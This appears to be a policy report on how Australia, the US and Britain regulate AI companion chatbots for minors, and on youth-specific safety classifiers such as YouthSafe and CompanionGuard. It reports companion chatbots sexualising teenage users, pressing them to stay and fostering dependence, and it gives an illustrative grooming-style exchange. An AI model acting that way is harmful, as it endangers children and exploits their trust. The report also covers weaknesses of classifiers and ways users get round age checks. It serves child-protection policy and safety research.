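Character.AI had many more users, banned pornography and employed moderators, all of which would raise its count. The comparison would be fairer if it included how many users each company had, how many complaints it rejected and how much harmful material it found without a report.

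The companies' responses to child sexual abuse material had gaps too. Character.AI banned or suspended users when it detected new material (material that nobody had previously identified and added to a database) in a model's reply, but not when it detected a request for it in their messages. It reported known material to America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but not new material it found in users' messages. Neither Chai nor Nomi said that it reported either kind, though Australian standards require companion companies to report both.

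### What the companies changed and what they promised

| Company | Changes it said it had made | Changes it promised or was still working on |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Age assurance for Australian users and an end to open-ended chat for minors there | A tool to detect distress and step in |
| Chai | No more free access in Australia | A system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm and child sexual abuse |
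| Chub AI | Withdrawal from Australia | None |
| Nomi | A hidden instruction telling companions to reject child sexual abuse and encouragement of self-harm | Further age assurance |

eSafety also credits Chai with upgrades to user reporting and Nomi with better detection of harmful material. It includes these in a list of improvements that companies had made "or intended to make", so it isn't clear how much of this work they had finished.

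Character.AI made the most important change for minors who kept using a service, because it removed their access to open-ended chat. eSafety dates the Australian change to early 2026, although the company had announced November 2025 as the end date.

Chai told the regulator that, as of 8 March 2026, Australians could still download its app but could no longer chat without a paid subscription. The price will put off many teenagers, especially those who would try the app only because a friend mentioned it. But a subscription isn't an age check, and a teenager who can pay through a family account may still get in.

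Nomi's hidden instruction on what the model should refuse is the weakest of the changes. If the model doesn't follow it, only a separate check can stop its reply from reaching the user.

### Chub AI's withdrawal

Chub AI now blocks visitors whose internet connection appears to be in Australia. It told the regulator, eSafety, that it had blocked all explicit companions there from July 2025, then the whole site on 1 October. That was two weeks before eSafety sent its notice, so the notice can't have caused the withdrawal, though eSafety describes it as one of the changes that followed the notice process. Earlier contact with eSafety or the prospect of the new codes may have influenced the company, or one of the dates may be wrong.

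The block probably affected few children directly. In eSafety's survey, about eight of the 1,950 respondents (0.4%) had ever used Chub AI. Users can also get around location blocks. Before it withdrew, the site showed Australians who searched for some restricted companions a message suggesting a way around the restriction.

The withdrawal also doesn't remove any characters, and people with saved copies can still use them. But the block stops most Australian teenagers from reaching the site where Graphika found nearly all of the characters presented as sexualised minors.

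### The age-restricted material codes

Most of the Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect on 9 March 2026. They cover eight parts of the online industry, including app stores and AI chatbots. An older set of rules deals with material that is unlawful for users of any age.

| Rules | Material | What a companion company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful Material Codes and Standards | Child sexual exploitation and abuse, support for terrorism, extreme crime and violence | Work to prevent it for everyone |
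| Age-Restricted Material Codes | Pornography, high-impact violence, and material on self-harm, suicide and disordered eating | Keep it from under-18s |

According to eSafety, a company that runs a companion chatbot can keep sexual material from minors either by stopping the chatbot from generating it for anyone or by introducing appropriate age assurance. A platform that wants to offer explicit chat to adults must therefore find out which users are adults. The codes also require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information.

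The requirements vary with the risk. Companies must put age checks on the features most likely to produce adult material. Medium-risk services can go without them if they have extra protections to stop children from generating such material. A company could verify a user's age with a document, estimate it from a face scan or infer it from behaviour, but a birth date that nobody checks isn't enough. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, said relying on self-declared age was "no longer good enough" in Australia.

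eSafety can ask the Federal Court for penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach. eSafety mentions this penalty for companies that breach a direction to comply, so a company would presumably receive an order before facing the largest fines.

App stores had until 9 September 2026 to assess their risks and work out their obligations, which include checking users' ages for apps rated for adults only. Apple had already announced such checks for its Australian store in February. These checks should help with adult-rated apps, but not with romantic companions rated for teenagers or platforms opened in a web browser.

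The codes cover sexual characters better than hateful ones. A character that promotes terrorism falls under the older rules, and a graphically violent one may be age-restricted. But an ordinary racist character, such as the one the boy in Yu and colleagues' interviews made, doesn't seem to fall into either category.

eSafety has said that it is monitoring compliance with the codes and enforcing them. The companies' answers can't show whether the codes work, because they describe a period that ended five months before the codes began. eSafety's survey of children ended on 4 March, five days before they took effect, so it could serve as a baseline. It asked children about the past four weeks as well as whether they had ever used a companion, and a repeat of the first question would show whether current use had fallen.

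Testing the services directly would be quicker. Opening test accounts in Australia with an adult's birth date would show which services ask for more proof of age and how much explicit material appears before they ask.

### The Digital Duty of Care law

While the codes set rules for particular kinds of material, the Digital Duty of Care law requires companies to look for and reduce foreseeable risks in their services. *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as a duty to provide a safe online environment as far as is reasonably practicable.

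On 25 November 2026 the Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23, and the House of Representatives approved it by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) links to Parliament's record of the bill's third reading that day.

The law covers social media, games, apps and AI chatbots. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of its requirements. Companies must assess their risks in writing every year, protect under-18s from pornography and material on suicide and eating disorders, and flag major design changes that could create new harms. Users must prove their age to see pornography and can opt out of algorithmic feeds.

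The opt-out could reduce teenagers' exposure to clips and promotions for companion apps, but those who enjoy the feed have little reason to turn it off.

The government originally proposed a maximum fine of A$109 million, but the Greens, a minor party whose votes it needed in the Senate, got this changed to 5% of a company's global revenue. For Meta, that could be billions of dollars. For a company with revenue below A$2.18 billion, such as a small companion chatbot company, the new maximum could be lower than the original one. The final law would prevent this if it also set a fixed amount below which the maximum could not fall.

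Small companies aren't automatically exempt. Anika Wells, the communications minister, said the law would not cover low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website. A seven-person company whose chatbots can produce sexual material is hardly low-risk.

The Greens also secured a right to sue over harm caused by a platform's design or operation. Tina Popa, a law lecturer quoted by So, says the original plan aimed to prevent harm but gave people no dedicated right to compensation. An Australian family might therefore be able to bring a case like Megan Garcia's without waiting for eSafety to act. Popa was talking about social media companies, so courts may have to decide in the first cases how far the right extends to companion chatbots.

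Users who only want a harmful character removed need something simpler than a lawsuit. Sophie Scamps, an independent member of Parliament, proposed letting the telecommunications ombudsman handle complaints that platforms had failed to resolve. The government didn't accept this in the House, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). Access to an ombudsman would be especially useful to people whose companion app has no safety staff.

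Neither ABC News nor So says when companies must start complying, and Smalley still called the measure a "pending law" on the day of the vote. The government has said the duty will replace a range of existing codes and standards, which may include the codes that took effect in March.

### Emotional intimacy and dependence

The clause on chatbots came from Kate Chaney, another independent member, and wasn't in the draft the government published in September. The night before the House vote, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told an audience that people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a "huge wake up call" for Parliament.

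The version the House passed on 28 October covers chatbot content or behaviour that imitates emotional closeness, but only if it also "encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships". Bot Mutiny takes this wording from the Guardian. The Senate amended other parts of the bill in November, so the final text of the clause could differ.

The clause is narrower than the ban on emotional intimacy that some headlines described. A character that comforts a child after a bad day simulates intimacy without necessarily encouraging dependence, while one that tells the child to stay home and talk to it instead of seeing friends would do both. According to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, the amendment adds such behaviour to the law's definition of harmful material and conduct but doesn't bar children from using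 chatbots.

The clause covers something that a filter for sexual content would miss. A character can press a child for more time together, as some did in the 2025 test of Character.AI, without writing anything explicit.

Proving a breach may be difficult. One message can show that a character encouraged dependence, but showing that a service fostered it "in place of human relationships" may require evidence about a child's life over several months. The child might also have turned to the chatbot because they already had few friends. The evidence may have to come from different sources, since the company has the chat logs and parents are more likely to know about the child's friendships.

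Regulators would find it easier to look at design, such as whether a companion sends messages to bring a child back, objects when the child wants to leave or discourages the child from seeing other people. A company can remove those features without deciding whether any particular child has become dependent.

### The censorship objection

Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. David Brat, the US ambassador, argued that vaguely defined harms and very large fines would push platforms to remove lawful speech, and that the law would disproportionately burden American companies.

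The opposition's most specific complaint was about who could add new kinds of harm. The Liberal Party quotes Wells as saying that the test for a new serious harm "would ultimately be made by me", and accuses her of contradicting herself about whether the law applied to news websites. Those remarks came before the final amendments, but the worry about adding harms is reasonable because a future minister could use a broad power differently.

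Wells strongly denied that the law amounted to censorship and told opponents to propose an amendment if they cared about the problem. According to So, she said the law was not "about expressing an opinion" but about protecting children from content that promotes hatred of women, violence and harassment. Her explanation covers the law's purpose but not how much power the minister should have.

The objection is stronger for posts about politics than for the chatbot clause. A company that stops its character from urging a child to give up friends is changing how its own product talks, not silencing a user. Lawful fiction is still at some risk, because a company that fears a fine may find it easier to remove every romantic character from teenagers' accounts than to work out which ones encourage dependence.

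## The United States and Britain: disclosure rules, age checks and proposed bans

The United States has no federal law on companion chatbots, so teenagers' legal protection depends largely on which state they live in. Britain has the Online Safety Act, but Parliament passed it in 2023 mainly with social media and search engines in mind, and it covers only some chatbots. Politicians in both countries have proposed stricter rules, closer to Australia's codes.

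An example helps to compare these laws. A 14-year-old opens a link from a friend in a phone's browser and lands on an explicit user-made character. A foreign company runs the website, which asks visitors only to click a button saying they are adults.

### What California's SB 243 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls it the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots.

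The law applies to AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. Because this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how its maker markets it, it could also cover general assistants. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* expects uncertainty about which chatbots are covered, for instance over when repeated contact becomes a "sustained" relationship. The law exempts customer service bots, some video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. Anyone who makes a companion platform available to Californians counts as an operator, including foreign companies.

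| User | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human |
| Anyone | Have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish it, and refer users at risk to a crisis service |
| Anyone | Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors |
| A user the company knows is a minor | Always disclose that the chatbot is AI |
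| A user the company knows is a minor | Suggest a break at least every three hours during a continuing chat |
| A user the company knows is a minor | Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct |

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots*, applies the duties in the last three rows only to a user "that the operator knows is a minor". This limits the law a great deal. It doesn't require anyone to check ages, so a company that never asks users their age has fewer duties than one that does.

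SB 243's rule on sexual content is also narrower than Skadden's summary suggests. The summary mentions procedures to prevent sexually explicit material, but the law itself mentions only images and direct encouragement. A character could describe a sex scene to a 14-year-old in writing, as many characters in the earlier tests did, without sending a picture or telling the user to do anything. That chat might well be legal even if the company knew the user's age.

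Enforcement relies heavily on private lawsuits. Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*, another law firm's guide, explains that anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" (a real harm, not just annoyance that a company broke the law) from a violation can sue for a court order and at least $1,000 in damages. From July 2027, companies must also send the state annual reports on suicide prevention, but not on sexual content.

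Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. It would have kept minors from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including sexual conversations. He argued that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban. SB 300, a later bill by SB 243's author, Steve Padilla, again addresses sexual content and minors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists several industry groups, including TechNet, among the bill's opponents.

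### The GUARD Act's ban on companions for minors

The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would make companies check users' ages, which would avoid the problem of whether they know a user is a minor. As introduced, the bill required every chatbot user to have an account and prove their age with more than a typed birth date. Companies would have to block under-18s from companion chatbots.

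The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. According to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), the bill would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others. These penalties would cover general assistants as well as companions. All chatbots would have to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals.

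At the end of June, the bill was still waiting for a full Senate vote, and it doesn't appear to have become law since. Congress has several competing proposals, including the SAFE KIDS Act, which emphasises safety, privacy and tools for parents (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). On 29 June the House passed its own package on children's online safety by a large majority, but differences with Senate bills left its future unclear (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee has since advanced four rival bills, some of them on chatbots. Several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

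### State bans and age checks by app stores

State legislators haven't waited for Congress and had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026).

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed S 9051, which would ban companies from offering companion chatbots to under-18s. The bill still needed the governor's signature at that point. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the state attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation.

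Definitions matter more for a ban than for a disclosure rule, because a company outside the definition can carry on as before. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to get state rules written to exempt some of their key products. A state rule that exempts general assistants does not cover the chatbots that most children use, including for role play.

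Utah and Texas instead put the age check in the app store. Their laws require the store to determine a user's age group, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and pass the age group to the app's developer. Utah's main requirements were due to start in May 2026. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, days before it would have taken effect, and Texas appealed.

California's version, AB 1043, is due to start in January 2027. Whoever sets up a device will be prompted to enter the user's age or birth date, and the operating system will send apps the user's age bracket. Nobody checks the answer, but a parent setting up a child's first phone has less reason to lie than the child does. The law treats a developer who receives this signal as knowing the user's age bracket. If it works as written, many companion apps will no longer be able to avoid SB 243's duties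 by not asking users their age.

### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children, approve characters, enforce age limits, use personal information and make money from engagement.

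The FTC used a power that lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. As of December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published any findings. Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent its notices a month after the FTC and has published the answers. The FTC's list also leaves out the explicit character platforms, such as Chub AI, so even a thorough report would reveal little about the website in the example.

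### Which chatbots Britain's Online Safety Act covers

Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it is part of certain kinds of service. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a guide by Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the act, lists three: services where users share content with one another, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornographic images, video or audio. The act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce such material.

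Britain's Online Safety Act is more likely to cover user-made characters, because other people can use them. Ofcom's open letter of November 2024 treats whatever a "user chatbot" generates as user-generated content, according to DataGuidance. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, a law firm's analysis, cites a clause that counts content as a user's own if it comes from an automated tool the user has applied, even if the user doesn't control what the tool writes.

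The act covers a character that a user wrote and published on a platform, but it may not cover a companion that a company designed for private conversation, even if both send the same message. Companies whose services it covers must assess the risks to children and protect them from content such as encouragement of self-harm, serious violence and bullying.

The act has a larger gap for sexual chat. Services with pornography must use "highly effective" age assurance, so asking users to type a birth date or click a button isn't enough. But for this rule, the act's definition of pornographic content excludes material that consists only of text. A website that writes explicit scenes may therefore not need a proper age check, although it would if it sent equally explicit pictures or voice messages. The exception suited written erotica, which readers can't steer as they can a chatbot. In *Growing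 up in the online world* (2026), a progress statement by Britain's technology department (DSIT), a 13-year-old girl who had contacted the helpline Childline describes characters that became sexual. She had seen more explicit things online, but role play felt more real to her.

A service could also fall outside the pornography rules if safeguards such as keyword blockers stop it from generating pornography, according to Covington's *Ofcom Explains How the UK Online Safety Act Will Apply* (2025).

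### Ofcom's enforcement

Ofcom opened its first known investigation into a companion service on 15 January 2026. *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) concerns whether Novi, which runs a site with AI characters, has used age checks to keep children from pornography. In late 2025 the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users, including 100,000 to 300,000 in Britain, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. The case was still open in June, and Ofcom doesn't appear to have announced a result since.

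Ofcom has had more success with ordinary pornography sites. In September 2026 it fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced checks (Ofcom, 2026). Another provider, AVS Group, missed the deadline for paying its fines but added age checks to all 18 sites under investigation, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance*.

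Some foreign companies won't cooperate. 4chan sued Ofcom in an American court in August 2025, arguing that the regulator had no authority over it. Ofcom can ask a court to make other companies block a service or stop doing business with it, according to *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. Such an order doesn't require the foreign company's consent, though a blocked site can come back under a new address.

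### What changed in British law in 2026

In April 2026, Parliament passed two laws that let ministers extend the rules without a new act. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* predicts that the government will use these laws to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. One of the two, the Crime and Policing Act, also creates offences aimed at AI tools that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the act also lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content.

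In June the government announced a plan to make chatbot services whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships keep out under-18s. Teenagers could still use general assistants, but anyone who wanted a feature that allowed explicit conversation would have to prove they were an adult. The plan would also cover written sexual role play, which the current age-check rule leaves out.

A fuller response in July, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (2026), added compulsory breaks for under-18s without specifying their length or frequency. The government acknowledged that some chatbots remained outside the Online Safety Act and promised to close this loophole for illegal content. The first regulations, due by the end of 2026, deal with a ban on social media for under-16s. The government promised the remaining regulations within a year of the July document, so the chatbot rules may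 not arrive until the summer of 2027.

*AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS, reports critics' concern that a ban based on a service's main purpose may miss general companion apps where users create intimate characters themselves. Character.AI, for instance, offered mafia boss and school crush characters alongside study helpers. The rule on features might cover such a platform, but its operator could argue that it did not design open-ended chat for sex.

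In September, Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told Parliament that the government would require major technology companies to build protections for children into their devices, and would require apps used by children to block nudity (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). This could keep a character's explicit pictures off a child's phone, but not its explicit messages. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) announced changes in November that recommend tools for detecting previously unknown images of child sexual abuse and bans for users who generate such material. These changes cover illegal content, not explicit chat between a teenager and an adult character.

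### Whether any of these laws would stop the 14-year-old's chat

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the chat |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force | None while the site doesn't know the user's age |
| App-store age checks | Vary by state | None, because the link opens in a browser |
| New York's S 9051 | Passed by the legislature in June | Would ban the site from offering the character |
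| GUARD Act | Federal bill | Would require proof of age and keep the teenager out |
| Online Safety Act | In force | Requires an age check if the site publishes pornographic pictures, video or audio, but probably not for text alone |
| British plan of June 2026 | Chatbot regulations still to come | Would keep the teenager out if the site's main purpose is sexual |

The Online Safety Act is the law already in force that is most likely to stop the chat. It applies to foreign services with links to Britain, and the friend's link wouldn't bypass an age check at the entrance. But if the character produces only text, the site probably doesn't need an age check. Telling the character "I'm 14" might help in California, because the company would then have reason to know the user's age, but it would only have to act on images and direct encouragement.

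Some American states also have age-check laws that might apply. Texas requires checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. An explicit character site may well pass that threshold if its cards and pictures count, but it's unclear how to count replies that are generated only when a user types something.

All of these rules also depend on the foreign company complying or on someone forcing it to. A family in California could sue and win, then find that the company had no money or property in the United States. Britain's power to have a site blocked is more useful in such cases because Ofcom doesn't need to collect anything from the company.

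### The privacy objection

A site that uses age checks to keep out minors has to check adults too. Adults who may want to keep their visits secret must then give a face scan or an identity document to a company they may not trust. These records can be stolen. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from an outside company. Some of those users had sent the photos to prove their age.

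A site only needs confirmation that a visitor is over 18, not the visitor's identity. An outside company can check an identity document, send back a yes or no and delete the file. This reduces the privacy risk only if the company does delete it, so a law that requires age checks should also limit how long anyone may keep the data. SB 243 avoids this risk by requiring no checks, but it therefore gives almost no protection to a teenager who hides their age.

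Checking ages on the device would mean fewer copies of the same documents. Apple introduced age assurance in its operating system in 2026, according to Hansard. But a device check works on a website only if the browser passes on the result and the site uses it.

### Free speech and the courts

*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the bill infringes on free speech and cuts parents out of the decision, and that companions can also act as tutors, coaches or therapists for minors. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that civil liberties groups find the bill's language too broad.

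American courts have treated narrow and broad age checks differently. In June 2025, in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults of proving their age is incidental. But a judge blocked Texas's app-store law, which covered apps of all kinds, comparing it to making every bookshop check every customer's age at the door.

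The first ruling gives age checks for explicit characters a good chance of surviving a court challenge, although the Supreme Court wasn't considering chatbots. The GUARD Act's ban on companions is more vulnerable, because it would also keep teenagers from conversations with no sexual content. Its supporters could argue that a chatbot's output isn't protected speech. At an early stage of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the judge wasn't prepared to hold that the output was protected, but the case settled before a higher court could decide.

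The argument about parents is weaker in practice. Ambrose, who also writes for ITIF, prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards to age verification and blanket bans. But many parents would never set controls because, as the Australian survey showed, parents often don't know that their child uses a companion. Parental choice is also irrelevant to explicit sites, which have no version for children.

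### Evasion and the move to less safe sites

In a survey by the charity Internet Matters, cited in the British government's July response, 32% of children admitted getting around age checks. The most common methods were giving a false birth date (13% of those aged 9 to 16) and using someone else's account (9%). A false birth date defeats only checks that are already inadequate for pornography under British law, so these figures are better evidence about weak checks than strong ones. Borrowing a parent's or older sibling's account is harder to prevent.

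British or Australian users can also use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be somewhere else. The British government decided not to ban VPNs or restrict them by age, because they have legitimate uses and children more often use them for privacy. It has asked Ofcom to study what services can do to detect evasion.

A stricter law might also send teenagers to worse sites. CMS reports that after Character.AI announced its ban for minors, several small developers launched services to attract the teenagers it was turning away, and advertised these services on social media. CMS says such apps are cheap to build and generally far less safe, but it doesn't estimate how many teenagers moved to them.

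This is a good reason to enforce the rules against both well-known companies and small foreign sites, and to stop social networks from carrying their adverts. It's a weaker reason to leave explicit sites open, since a 14-year-old who clicked on a friend's link only out of curiosity may not look for another site.

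## Safety classifiers built for young users

Even with a perfect age check, a service that lets a 14-year-old chat still has to decide which replies are acceptable. Companies usually leave this to safety classifiers, and most of the well-known ones follow general standards that don't account for the user's age.

### Why a filter made for adults can miss harm to a minor

Suppose a 13-year-old girl is talking to a character whose card describes him as a 35-year-old guitar teacher. She writes that she has argued with her best friend, and he replies, "You're so much more grown-up than your friends." Twenty messages later, she says her mother is calling her to dinner. "Stay a bit longer," he answers. "And let's keep our talks between us."

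A filter for explicit language would block nothing here. Between two adults, the same words might be clumsy flattery. A filter that receives only the latest exchange can't connect the request for secrecy with the earlier compliment. If the character card described a cousin helping the girl plan a surprise party for her mother, keeping their talks secret would be innocent. To judge the last reply properly, a classifier needs the user's age, the earlier conversation and the card.

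In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often problems appear only after the first reply. One language model played a user who pushed for a particular kind of harmful reply, while each of ten models played a companion from a character card. On average, 9.8% of one-reply conversations were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of seven-reply conversations. Part of that rise is because each additional reply is another chance to fail. But only 16% of the unsafe seven-reply conversations had an unsafe first reply, so a test of only the first reply would have missed most of them. The simulated users weren't specifically minors.

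A friendly reply can also be harmful because of the message it answers. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) classed 35.7% of Character.AI's replies to simulated users as harmful. The figure was 60.3% for supportive replies to users who intended to do something risky.

### The chats behind YouthSafe

In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for conversations between young people and chatbots. They trained and tested it on YAIR (Youth AI Risk), a dataset they also built.

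The real conversations came from 11 teenagers and four adults aged 18 to 21, all in the United States. They exported their chat histories and chose to share 344 conversations from ChatGPT, Character.AI, Snapchat's and Meta's assistants, and Poe. The researchers split these into 3,999 snippets, each a single exchange between the user and the chatbot. They labelled every snippet using an expanded version of their earlier taxonomy of risks, and marked 918 (23%) as risky.

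Many kinds of risk were rare or absent in these chats, so the researchers added synthetic snippets. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated 20 scenarios for each type of risk, specifying details such as the young person's age and the chatbot's persona. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that refused such requests less often, then wrote the dialogues. Three language models checked whether each snippet showed the intended risk, and the researchers checked a sample of 1,720 themselves. This added 8,450 snippets, for a total of 12,449.

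| Category | All snippets | From real chats |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual and intimate boundary violations | 1,714 | 398 |
| Self-harm, grooming and mental health | 1,173 | 283 |
| Undue influence and manipulation | 1,065 | 328 |
| Misinformation and inappropriate advice | 950 | 150 |
| Privacy and data exploitation | 685 | 41 |
| Developmental, social and learning harm | 667 | 42 |
| Bias, stereotyping and discrimination | 624 | 23 |
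| Toxic or abusive language | 478 | 58 |
| Misuse of the chatbot by the user | 395 | 25 |
| Violence, threats and aggression | 359 | 104 |
| Identity abuse and impersonation | 43 | 0 |

A snippet can belong to several categories. The last column shows what 15 young people had encountered or written in ordinary use. About one exchange in ten involved a sexual or intimate boundary violation, while fewer than one in 150 involved bias or discrimination. These shares can't be taken as typical of young people in general, since a few heavy role-play users could have supplied most of the sexual snippets. The sexual category also covers 19 types of risk, including some that users started themselves.

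The models refused to write some of the most serious examples, including simulated child abuse and hateful speech by a chatbot, so YAIR is probably weakest on some of the material that is most important for a classifier to catch.

### YouthSafe against five other classifiers

Yu and colleagues made YouthSafe by fine-tuning Aegis, an existing classifier, on most of the dataset. They tested it on 2,921 other snippets, 1,852 risky and 1,069 safe, and compared it with the standard version of Aegis, two other open models, and moderation tools from OpenAI and Google. The open models could be given YAIR's categories, but the OpenAI and Google tools used their own.

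| Classifier | Risky snippets it caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | 91% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 92% |
| Google's Perspective API | 23% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 44% | 89% |
| Aegis | 66% | 84% |
| YouthSafe | 89% | 88% |

Much of YAIR consists of things OpenAI's tool was never meant to detect, such as bad advice or a chatbot asking for personal details, so the 5% figure doesn't mean that the tool misses 95% of sexual or violent messages. Aegis is a fairer comparison because it had YAIR's definitions, and it still missed a third of the risky snippets.

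YouthSafe did much better than the other tools on the subtler categories. It missed 12% of the snippets about self-harm, grooming and mental health, compared with 25% for Aegis and more than 84% for three of the other tools. It missed 17% of the snippets about developmental and social harm, while every other tool missed at least 57%.

It was worse at naming the right category, which matters if a service offers a helpline in one case and blocks a sexual reply in another. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.77 for sexual content and 0.66 for self-harm and grooming.

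YouthSafe also had an advantage in this test because about 73% of the snippets were synthetic, written by the same process as much of its training data. Its rivals had not been trained on that data. The published F1 scores, which combine the table's two columns, are also high partly because 63% of the test snippets were risky. YouthSafe scored 0.88 and Aegis 0.74, but a program that flagged every message would have scored 0.78.

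When the researchers trained the classifier without the real chats, the share of its flags that were correct fell from 88% to 80%. Leaving out the synthetic chats instead reduced the share of risky snippets it caught from 89% to 67%. The real chats seem to have taught the classifier what harmless teenage conversation looks like, which is hard to learn from examples that a language model wrote to illustrate risks.

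### False alarms and other untested costs

YouthSafe's results imply that it flagged about 224 of the 1,069 safe snippets, or 21%. The real conversations averaged about 12 exchanges, so at that rate a harmless conversation of average length would trigger two or three false alarms. If a company blocked every flagged reply, teenagers would soon be as annoyed as the Character.AI users who complained about interruptions to cuddling.

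The share of correct flags would also be lower in ordinary use, where most messages are safe. If 23% of exchanges were risky, as in the real chats, and the error rates stayed the same, YouthSafe would correctly flag about 204 of every 1,000 exchanges and wrongly flag about 161, so 44% of its flags would be false. The actual figure could be higher or lower, because the paper doesn't give separate error rates for real chats.

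YouthSafe's published mistakes show how difficult these judgements are. It flagged a role play with a horror-film killer as violent, although the teenager was only joking with the character. It failed to flag a character that encouraged a boy who hoped to marry a girl he liked. The researchers had labelled that exchange as undue influence, but many parents would disagree.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each exchange without the earlier conversation, so YouthSafe would have to judge the guitar teacher's "stay a bit longer" out of context. They also didn't run YouthSafe on a live companion platform, where teenagers could learn to work around it, or measure whether it reduced harm. *CAREBench* (2026), a later child-safety benchmark, describes YAIR as unreleased, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

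The rival classifiers are also dated. *GrandGuard* (2026) describes how developers have since moved from fixed lists of categories towards models that can apply a policy written in ordinary language. Liao and colleagues tested one of these, gpt-oss-safeguard, along with their own classifier, CompanionGuard, which receives the earlier conversation as well as the latest reply. CompanionGuard scored 0.77 at separating safe from unsafe replies, compared with 0.59 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did slightly better than CompanionGuard without special training. A company might get good results by giving a strong general model a written policy for teenagers, though running such a model on every message would presumably cost more.

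CompanionGuard's score fell to 0.59 on one collection of real companion conversations. YouthSafe's score might well fall similarly on chats from people whose conversations weren't in its training data.

### What child safety practitioners wanted beyond a refusal

After a classifier flags a message, someone still has to decide what the young user sees next. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) put this question to 19 people who work with vulnerable young people in the United States, including social workers, educators, therapists and psychologists. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes its own chatbot.

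The researchers had an AI tool draft 100 messages from imaginary young people in trouble, based on risks they had found in documented cases of harm, and chose 12. In one, a 14-year-old wanted gift ideas for a boyfriend who was turning 33. In others, a 12-year-old with little food at home asked how to take some from a shop, and a child wanted to leave home with a younger brother. The researchers sent each message to real chatbots and picked two contrasting replies. In interviews in July and August 2025, each participant usually saw two or three of these cases and said how they would respond and whether each reply would leave the child better or worse off.

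One chatbot helped the 14-year-old choose a present. The reply contained nothing explicit, so an ordinary content filter would probably have passed it, but the practitioners were alarmed that it ignored the man's age. They approved of another reply that pointed out the age difference and explained why it was a concern.

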